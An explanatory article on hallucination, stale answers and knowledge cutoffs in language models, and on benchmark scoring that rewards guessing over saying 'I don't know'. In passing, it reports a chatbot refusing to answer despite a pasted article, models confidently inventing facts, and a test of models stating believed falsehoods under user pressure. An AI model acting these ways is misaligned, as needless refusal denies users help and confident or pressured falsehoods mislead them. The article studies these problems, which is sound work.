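# Limits on factual accuracy and knowledge updating in deployed language models

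## How a language model learns facts and when it stops

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It computes each piece using billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on a very large body of writing. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. Many people now use chatbots to look things up, so it matters how accurate, honest and current their answers are. The weights normally stop changing when a company releases the model, so they don't reflect later events.

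If someone asks a chatbot who holds an office that changed hands last month, it may name someone who never held the office. It may name the previous office-holder without expressing any doubt. Or it may say it cannot answer, even though the user has just pasted a news article with the right name into the conversation.

Journalists have found real cases of chatbots giving an outdated name. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to four chatbots. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reported that one answer named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis, after he had died and Leo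 XIV had succeeded him.

It is just as easy to get a model to invent a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

### What the training objective rewards

The first training stage, pretraining, consists of prediction. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a little more. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text gives the probability that the model assigns to that text. The number that pretraining tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues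 (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the training distribution $p$, $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such texts. The loss on a text is higher when the model assigns it a lower probability. For example, suppose the name that follows "The chancellor of Germany is" is a single token. With natural logarithms, the loss on that token is about 0.1 if the model gave the actual name a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave the name a probability of 0.01.

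The loss has no term for truth, so it rewards the model for assigning high probability to a false sentence in the training text just as it does for a true one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, explains that the model sees only examples of fluent language, with no statements labeled true or false. The model can still learn facts indirectly. People write correct sentences about the capital of France far more often than incorrect ones, so a model that predicts their writing well will usually get the capital right.

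A model that learns facts by predicting text can also learn outdated ones. Years of news text paired the office of German chancellor with Olaf Scholz, so a model trained on text from those years will give his name most of the probability, even after he has left office. This is good prediction by the only standard pretraining applies, which is how well the model predicts its training text.

Models get birthdays wrong for another reason. A date nearly always follows "was born on", so even a model with no information about the person gives most of its probability to dates and produces one. OpenAI compares this with trying to learn pets' birthdays from their photographs, because birthdays follow no pattern, unlike spelling and matching parentheses, which a model can learn with enough data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even error-free training text leads to some errors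 of this sort.

### How facts get into the weights

A language model learns facts from its training text and doesn't store them in a table with a row for each one. To study how it learns them, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a name and six attributes (birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of residence), and the researchers generated the biographies from a pool of sentence templates. They then tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so a right answer showed that it had learned the fact and not just memorised a sentence.

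The model learned in three phases. It first picked up general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at exactly the level of an ideal guesser who knows those statistics but nothing about any individual. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the size of the population. In the third phase, after the plateau, the model began to connect particular people with their attributes.

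During the plateau, the model was building the circuits that recall depends on. The researchers showed this by transplanting attention patterns from a model that had already left the plateau, which made the plateau disappear. Attention is the mechanism that passes information between positions in a text. In their account, which draws on earlier studies, once the circuits are built, an early attention layer gathers the parts of a name. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, work roughly like a store of keys and values, with the name as the key and facts about the person as the value. A late attention layer then picks out the fact needed to complete the sentence.

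In the same experiment, as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident but wrong predictions about people who were not in its training data. Its confidence was lower for these people than for those in the training data, so confidence could still help distinguish the two groups. But the model no longer fell back on the general statistics for unfamiliar people, as it had during the plateau.

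These were toy models (44 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary) trained on artificial data. In models trained on real text, repetition helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee that a fact is learned or retained. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked new facts through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. Each encounter with a fact raised its probability a little, but some of the gain then faded, so knowledge built up only when the encounters came fast enough to outpace the fading. The experiments in *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing facts from training text into models, compared checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart. Between checkpoints, the models forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in the interval and learned 8% of those that had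 appeared ten times or fewer.

When an office changes hands shortly before the training data end, a model is more likely to name the wrong holder, because few texts mention the new one and a great many mention the old one.

### Post-training, release and the knowledge cutoff

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant through worked examples, feedback from people or other models, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure strengthens those that score well. Anthropic (2026) says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and diverse data to give it language capabilities, then used "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. Post-training shapes what a model does with its knowledge,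 including when it declines to answer. It can also remove some falsehoods learned in pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues give common misconceptions and conspiracy theories as examples.

Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. One reason not to keep training it on each day's news is that learning new facts can damage its knowledge of old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their finished model on new people, its knowledge of the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies repaired part of the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Testing is probably a practical reason as well. Anthropic publishes test results for each model it releases, and those results apply to one particular set of weights, so a model that changed every day would need to be retested every day.

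So a chatbot does not, by default, learn from the people who use it. A user who corrects it about the chancellor does not change the weights, so the next user gets the old answer. At most, the correction can become training data for a later model. According to Anthropic, the training data for Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback and conversations that users have allowed the company to train on.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. A model falls further behind the longer it stays in service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's cutoff as June 2026, its release date as 1 September 2026 and its retirement date as no earlier than 1 September 2027. The model was therefore about two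 months behind at release and will be at least fourteen months behind at retirement. A higher version number does not guarantee a later cutoff, since Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have the same one. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that the models may lack accurate information about anything after their cutoffs.

### What the model can read while it answers

A model can draw an answer from its weights or from its context window, the text available to it while it writes. This text includes the user's question, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any documents that someone has supplied. Context windows have grown to one million tokens for Fable 5.2 and slightly more for GPT-6 Astra. If the window contains an article about Merz taking office, the model can answer "Merz" even if its weights favour "Scholz". Web search works the same way, by fetching pages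 and placing them in the window. Reading a text does not change the weights, and a new conversation starts without the article unless someone supplies it again.

Models also use facts in their context differently from facts in their training data. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that a model that reads "A robin is a bird" in its context can infer that robins can fly. Seeing the same sentence during pretraining did not make "Robins can fly" any more probable. These models are several generations old, and the example may well not hold for current ones, but it shows how a model can be trained on a sentence without learning what follows from it.

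### Being wrong, declining and being calibrated

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. The made-up birthdays are clear cases. The Scholz answer is less clear. It fits this definition, but Kalai and colleagues note that another common definition covers only output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt, and "Scholz" had plenty of grounding. The term "stale answer", for an answer that was once true and has since become false, avoids this disagreement. The distinction also matters in practice, because a model might learn to withhold answers about facts that were rare in its training data, but the stale name may be among the best-attested facts in its weights.

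Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". OpenAI sorts responses to a question with one right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. Abstaining prevents an error but gives up the chance of a right answer. The chatbot that ignores the pasted article gives up that chance for no benefit.

Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on how likely it is to be right, so calibration matters. The literature uses "calibration" in two senses that are easy to confuse.

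Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model answers ten questions with 70% confidence in each answer, it should get about seven right. If it gets four right, it was overconfident, and if it gets all ten right, it was underconfident. A serious test needs many more questions, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, a model that guesses a birthday at random and gives the guess a confidence of 1 in 365 is perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong.

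Distributional calibration, the property that the hallucination theorems use, is weaker. A model is calibrated in this sense if the texts to which it gives a probability above some threshold have the same total probability under the model as under the training distribution. If such texts make up 30% of the training distribution, they should also make up about 30% of what the model generates. The model need not state any confidence. Pretraining pushes the two totals to match, because if they differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model with no knowledge of the language would have this property if it gave every text the same probability.

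### Accuracy and honesty

A statement is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model has reason to believe. A model that names Scholz because everything in its training pointed to him is inaccurate but arguably honest. A model that has no basis for an answer, picks a name and presents it as certain is not being honest, even if the name happens to be right.

Anthropic tests factual knowledge and honesty under pressure separately. For factual knowledge, it asks questions on 41 subjects without letting the model look anything up, and marks each answer as right, wrong or declined. For honesty under pressure, it uses MASK, a public test of whether a model will say something it believes to be false when a user or its instructions push it to, though it is disputed whether language models have beliefs. The results can diverge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more factual questions right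 than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, and slightly more wrong, but it stuck to what it believed less often on MASK. Anthropic also counts the factual test as a measure of honesty, because it holds that an honest model should admit ignorance instead of guessing.

Researchers disagree about which of these facts is most damaging. Some argue that fitting a model to text makes certain falsehoods unavoidable, while others argue that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. They also dispute whether a text predictor can be honest at all and how much it matters that the weights stay fixed. Much then depends on how often current models are wrong, whether they can learn to indicate how likely their answers are to be correct, and how far search, further training or learning after release can make up for what is missing from the weights.

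## The view that training on text makes some falsehoods unavoidable

Several researchers have tried to prove that language models must state falsehoods, however large or well designed they are. One line of proof uses statistics to set a minimum error rate for facts that the training text barely mentions. Another uses the theory of computation to show that every model must fail on some questions, but it does not show that anyone will ask those questions.

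The statistical argument began with Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They assumed ideal conditions: an unchanging world, error-free training text, and a model that predicts text well. One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts text does well to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model writes such sentences by itself, nearly all will be false, because no rule links a person to what they ate for lunch. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

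### Writing valid text and recognising it

The *Nature* proof compares writing a valid text with recognising one. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training distribution $p$ contains only valid texts. The "is it valid" problem is to label a text as valid or erroneous when half of the test texts come from $p$ and half are picked uniformly at random from $E$.

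Any language model can act as the judge in this test. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of erroneous texts, and otherwise labels it an error. Theorem 1 links the model's mistakes as a judge to its mistakes as a writer:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an erroneous text, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it labels wrongly. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are far more erroneous texts than valid ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures departure from distributional calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

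The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the model's only misclassifications are errors labeled valid. The test picks each error with probability $1/(2|E|)$, because half of the items are errors and all errors are equally likely. But the model generates every text above the threshold with probability greater than $1/|E|$. Each misclassified error therefore adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

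Below the threshold, the misjudged texts are valid ones to which the model assigned too little probability. Suppose they make up 30% of the training distribution. They are then 15% of the test items, and doubling that gives 30% again. If the model is calibrated, 30% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of this output can be valid, because there are at most $|V|$ valid texts below the threshold and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors. If the model is not perfectly calibrated, its output below the threshold may fall short of 30% by up to $\delta$, so the theorem subtracts $\delta$.

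Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. Anyone with access to a model and its training text can estimate $\delta$ by comparing how many training texts and how many generated texts lie above the threshold.

The theorem means that models will write falsehoods wherever valid texts are hard to tell from errors. Sometimes they are hard to tell apart because the model is badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because it uses only "out of". If half of its prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time. Birthdays are hard for any model, because one that has never been trained on a person's birthday can only guess whether a given date is correct.

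### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use the training data to derive a minimum error rate for facts like birthdays. They assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. Each training example pairs a question with either an answer or "I don't know", and users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

The minimum depends on how often users will ask about facts that the training text never stated. Nobody can count unseen facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how common they are from the share of examples in a sample that appear exactly once. If a training example picked at random had arrived last, it would have been new only if its fact appeared nowhere else in the data. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates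 the chance that the next example will be new.

Nothing in the training text bears on the answer to a new question, so the proof can treat the answer as drawn after training has ended. On average, the model then labels half of the test items about such questions wrongly, whatever it has learned. Putting this into the theorem gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

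Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

Suppose a model trains on a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005. The third is also about 0.005, which leaves a floor of about 0.19 minus $\delta$. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong date in at least 19% of its responses. With a million statements, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the floor drops to about 0.08. With a hundred thousand, the bound is negative, so it sets no minimum error rate. The floor drops because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate of how many facts are missing,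 not because models trained on less data are more accurate.

A calibrated model can come close to this floor. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct one that would err at most about 20% of the time in the billion-statement example. It memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that response appears in the training distribution, and otherwise picks a date at random.

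This construction also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model declines to answer about as often as the writers of its training text did. Because those writers mostly knew the birthdays they wrote about, the model usually gives a date, even when it never learned the correct one.

For many kinds of fact, the bound does not make errors unavoidable. Training text names each country's capital many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for errors about anything that follows a rule, such as arithmetic. The bound also does not explain outdated answers like "Olaf Scholz", because the proof assumes that the world does not change.

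The theorem explains invented references to books and articles less well. A publication usually appears in several places, such as its author's web page, a CV, an index and other papers' bibliographies. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay $5,000 for submitting research that cited non-existent cases. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum rate of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how neural networks store titles, since a plain database built from the same text would be more reliable.

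It is also unclear how high the floor is for any real chatbot. The 20% for birthdays is an illustration, as is Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all posts about people's lunches might appear only once. They give two reasons to expect singletons to be common. Developers remove duplicates from training text, and much of the web is material like minutes of public meetings, whose details nobody repeats.

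### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows this share to be lower than the singleton rate when models are miscalibrated, and these models became less calibrated as singletons became more common.

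They then fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, data with fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations. The researchers also deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating a small part of the training data. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on fill-in questions stayed about the same, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

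The GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, responded differently. Late repetition made them hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8–10%.

These results support the theory's main prediction, though only for small models and artificial facts. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the article for the journal that published it. Miao and Kearns warn that a model treated this way may favour the repeated facts whenever it writes freely. Some of the improvement could therefore come from less varied output.

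### Questions that defeat every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) base their argument on computation rather than probability. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes in any string of text and always returns another. A "ground truth" function $f$ gives the one correct output for each string. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of $f$ on at least one string.

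Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. List every model in some class, at every stage of training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on. Number all possible questions in the same way. Then define the truth so that it contradicts model 0 on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on down the diagonal. With yes-or-no answers, the start of the table might look like this:

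| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues allow longer answers and define the correct answer to question n to differ from the answers of every model numbered n or lower. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

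The proof works for any class of models that a program can list. One such class is all models that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this class includes every existing language model. A similar result holds for any single computable model. A larger model, more training data or a better prompt would not help, and neither would a second model that checks the first, because the combination is still computable.

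Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call hallucination-free language models "mathematically impossible". Besides diagonalisation, they use the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model always answered yes or no and was wrong in only finitely many cases, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves the halting problem. Since that is impossible, any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

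These proofs explain little about the errors people usually complain about. Finding a birthday takes no difficult computation, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for hallucinations on problems a model can compute. They built the ground truth in their main theorems so that the models on the list would get it wrong, and they do not show that the facts people ask about resemble it. They do name some natural tasks that are too hard for models with limited running time. One is listing every string of a given length made from two characters, because the number of strings doubles with each added character.

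Xu and colleagues also concede that their theorem about individual models does not apply to a model that gets extra information from an outside source, such as a search engine or a calculator. They grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. That claim doesn't quite fit their formal definition, which counts any output other than the correct one as a failure and so would include "I don't know".

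### Validity and breadth

Theorists have also studied whether a program can learn to produce only valid text from examples alone. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan framed the question as a game, which *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes and extends. An opponent secretly picks a "language" (here, any infinite set of strings) from a collection the program knows, then reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the program must produce a string the opponent has not yet shown, and nobody tells it whether its string belongs to the language. The program succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan call generation in the limit.

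They proved that a program can succeed for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The set of all languages that a computer can check is countable, because the set of all computer programs is. If the strings stand for statements and the language for the true ones, the result is encouraging because it means a program can eventually stop making errors without any feedback. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and the errors could continue for longer than any real training run.

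Success can also mean less breadth, the share of the language that the program ever produces. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method sometimes covers a share so small that it counts as zero. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found a method that covers at least half of the language for every countable collection. No method can guarantee more, because the program isn't allowed to repeat the opponent's examples, which may make up the other half. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper cites related proofs that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss some valid text. A chatbot faces a similar choice between guessing at obscure facts and keeping to familiar ones.

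Panigrahi and colleagues changed the rules to allow infinitely many mistakes and asked how low the long-run error rate could be. For every rate above zero, they constructed a collection that a program can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. In another collection, the opponent can stop the program from producing any correct strings. They also showed that any required error rate can occur with any limit on breadth from zero to one half.

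All of these collections are necessarily uncountable, because a program can handle any countable collection with only finitely many mistakes. The forced error rates therefore do not arise for any collection of languages that computers can check, so it is hard to draw conclusions about chatbots from them.

### What "inevitable" means

Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", and OpenAI rejects the claim that it is, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Some writers have nonetheless taken these theorems to mean that people must live with hallucinations.

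The simplest counterexample is a look-up table that stores true answers and returns "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, and it is consistent with the statistical theorem because its $\delta$ is large. In the birthday example, the training distribution gives about 20% of its probability to dates that the table does not contain. The table gives all of that probability to "I don't know", so its $\delta$ is about 0.2, which cancels the floor of 0.19.

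The drawback is that the table no longer matches the training text, in which people state birthdays that the table does not contain. Someone who wants a birthday loses almost nothing, since the alternative is a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The word "calibrated" in Kalai and Vempala's title can mislead. A model that declines to answer when it has no information may be badly calibrated in the distributional sense, but its stated confidence can still match how often it is right.

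A look-up table can't write a letter or summarise an article. The theorem does not rule out a model that can do these things and still declines to answer when it should, because only pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero and developers can train the model further afterwards. Kalai and colleagues write that models should be poorly calibrated after such training, and GPT-4 did become less calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after reinforcement learning.

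Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data almost certainly hallucinates. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them will be false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no way to choose the true ones. For example, if 10% of a model's output consists of unseen statements, and at most one in a thousand of all unseen statements is true, then on average at least 9.99% of its output will be false.

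This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it has never read. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination even if the model still produces new statements. Their result is a good reason for a model not to guess at arbitrary facts, but it doesn't show that every new statement is risky.

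Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) respond to the argument from computation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that every model may be wrong on infinitely many inputs, and prove a slightly stronger version. But an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but a user would see an error only about once in a million questions.

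Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as users' questions and that the right answers do not change over time. It uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data. Long questions are rare, and a large enough training set will contain nearly all the short ones that people ask.

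The amount of data this takes can be enormous. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are more than $10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can avoid such requirements without making assumptions about language. They aim to show that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not diagonalisation, and they don't propose their program for practical use. Their argument about the cause is convincing, but they don't show that any developer could collect enough data.

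The amount of data also matters to the statistical argument. Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would make no errors. But more text also brings new facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections of data, the share of items that appear once stays about the same as the collection grows. If this is true of facts on the web, larger training sets will not eliminate the minimum error rate for pretrained models, and developers will have to teach them to decline to answer.

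Such teaching can make use of models' lower confidence about unfamiliar people, which Zucchet and colleagues found. Kalai and colleagues think that deployed models still guess mainly because "I don't know" earns no credit on the usual tests.

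## The view that models guess because tests reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to decline when it does not know the answer, yet released models still invent facts such as people's birthdays. In the second half of their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Developers compare models on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty in advance.

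### The arithmetic of guessing

OpenAI points out that a model guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" is certain to earn nothing. Over thousands of questions, guessing like this adds to the score. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, an abstention always scores zero and any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero, so the best response is never to abstain, however unsure the model is. This also holds for a model that can search the web, whenever the search fails to settle the question.

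Deducting points for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a model has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. Under plain accuracy, giving it has an expected score of 0.6, against 0 for abstaining. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, and the model does better to abstain. More generally, if the answer has probability $p$ of being right and an error costs $L$ points, answering is worthwhile when

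$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds $t$ can set the penalty for a wrong answer at $L = t/(1-t)$.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold for answering | Expected score of an answer 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

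OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, a misprint for 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should refuse to classify an item.

### What accuracy scores hide

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own small models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that each have one right answer. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it was wrong nearly three times as often. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models differ in more than their willingness to guess.

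Ravikumar rescored the SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024 with penalties of 1 and 2. The table shows scores for three of those models, and for OpenAI's pair rescored the same way, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
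| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −126 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −30 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of one point per error, Claude 3 Haiku overtakes GPT-4o, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A program that always answers "I don't know" beats every model in the table. This ranking is right for someone who loses a point for every error, but it does little to show which model can answer the most questions correctly. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores over a range of penalties, along with each model's abstention rate.

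### The survey of benchmarks

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. The benchmarks include tests of graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (Omni-MATH) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench), as well as the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark each response, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses on a scale from 1 to 10. Its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination. Language models also grade responses in three of the other nine benchmarks, so they may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as right.

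Researchers have built many tests specifically for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think that adding more will achieve little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. They contrast guessing with some chatbots' former habit of opening every reply with "Certainly". One extra test could fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other benchmarks, but a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly all of them.

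### How scores could shape a model

OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They can do so indirectly when a developer releases whichever version of a model scores best, or when it uses benchmark questions or similar ones for reinforcement learning, which makes the scoring rule the training reward.

Ravikumar cites two studies of reinforcement learning or similar training for reasoning. In one, Yin and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems that involved no tools, and the models became more likely to call tools they didn't have. In the other, Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models 24% worse on average, across 20 sets of questions, at abstaining when they should. These results fit the theory, because training that rewards only right answers never rewards declining to answer. However, the 24% figure comes from only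 two pairs of models.

Overconfidence probably has causes other than right-or-wrong scoring. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) followed four families of open models through post-training. One stage trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one. Across that stage, the models' confidence on multiple-choice questions rose about nine percentage points relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed. A new scoring rule for benchmarks would not remove that effect unless developers also changed the training.

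### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to use open rubrics, which state in the question how wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. In the *Nature* version, a note after the question instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below, say, 75%, and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. A right answer then scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. This is equivalent to the penalty of 3, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by four gives 1, 0 and −3.

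Some earlier tests deducted points for errors without telling the model. The preprint argues that no model can then be best at every penalty, unless it is always right, because a model that guesses more often does better when the penalty is low but worse when it is high. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adapt and do best at every level. Stating the penalty also makes the grading fair, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. Several national examinations have stated their penalties to human candidates, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

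Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on four frontier models using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. A model usually gives the same date twice if it knows a birthday, but often gives different dates if it is making one up, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three dates for Kalai's birthday.

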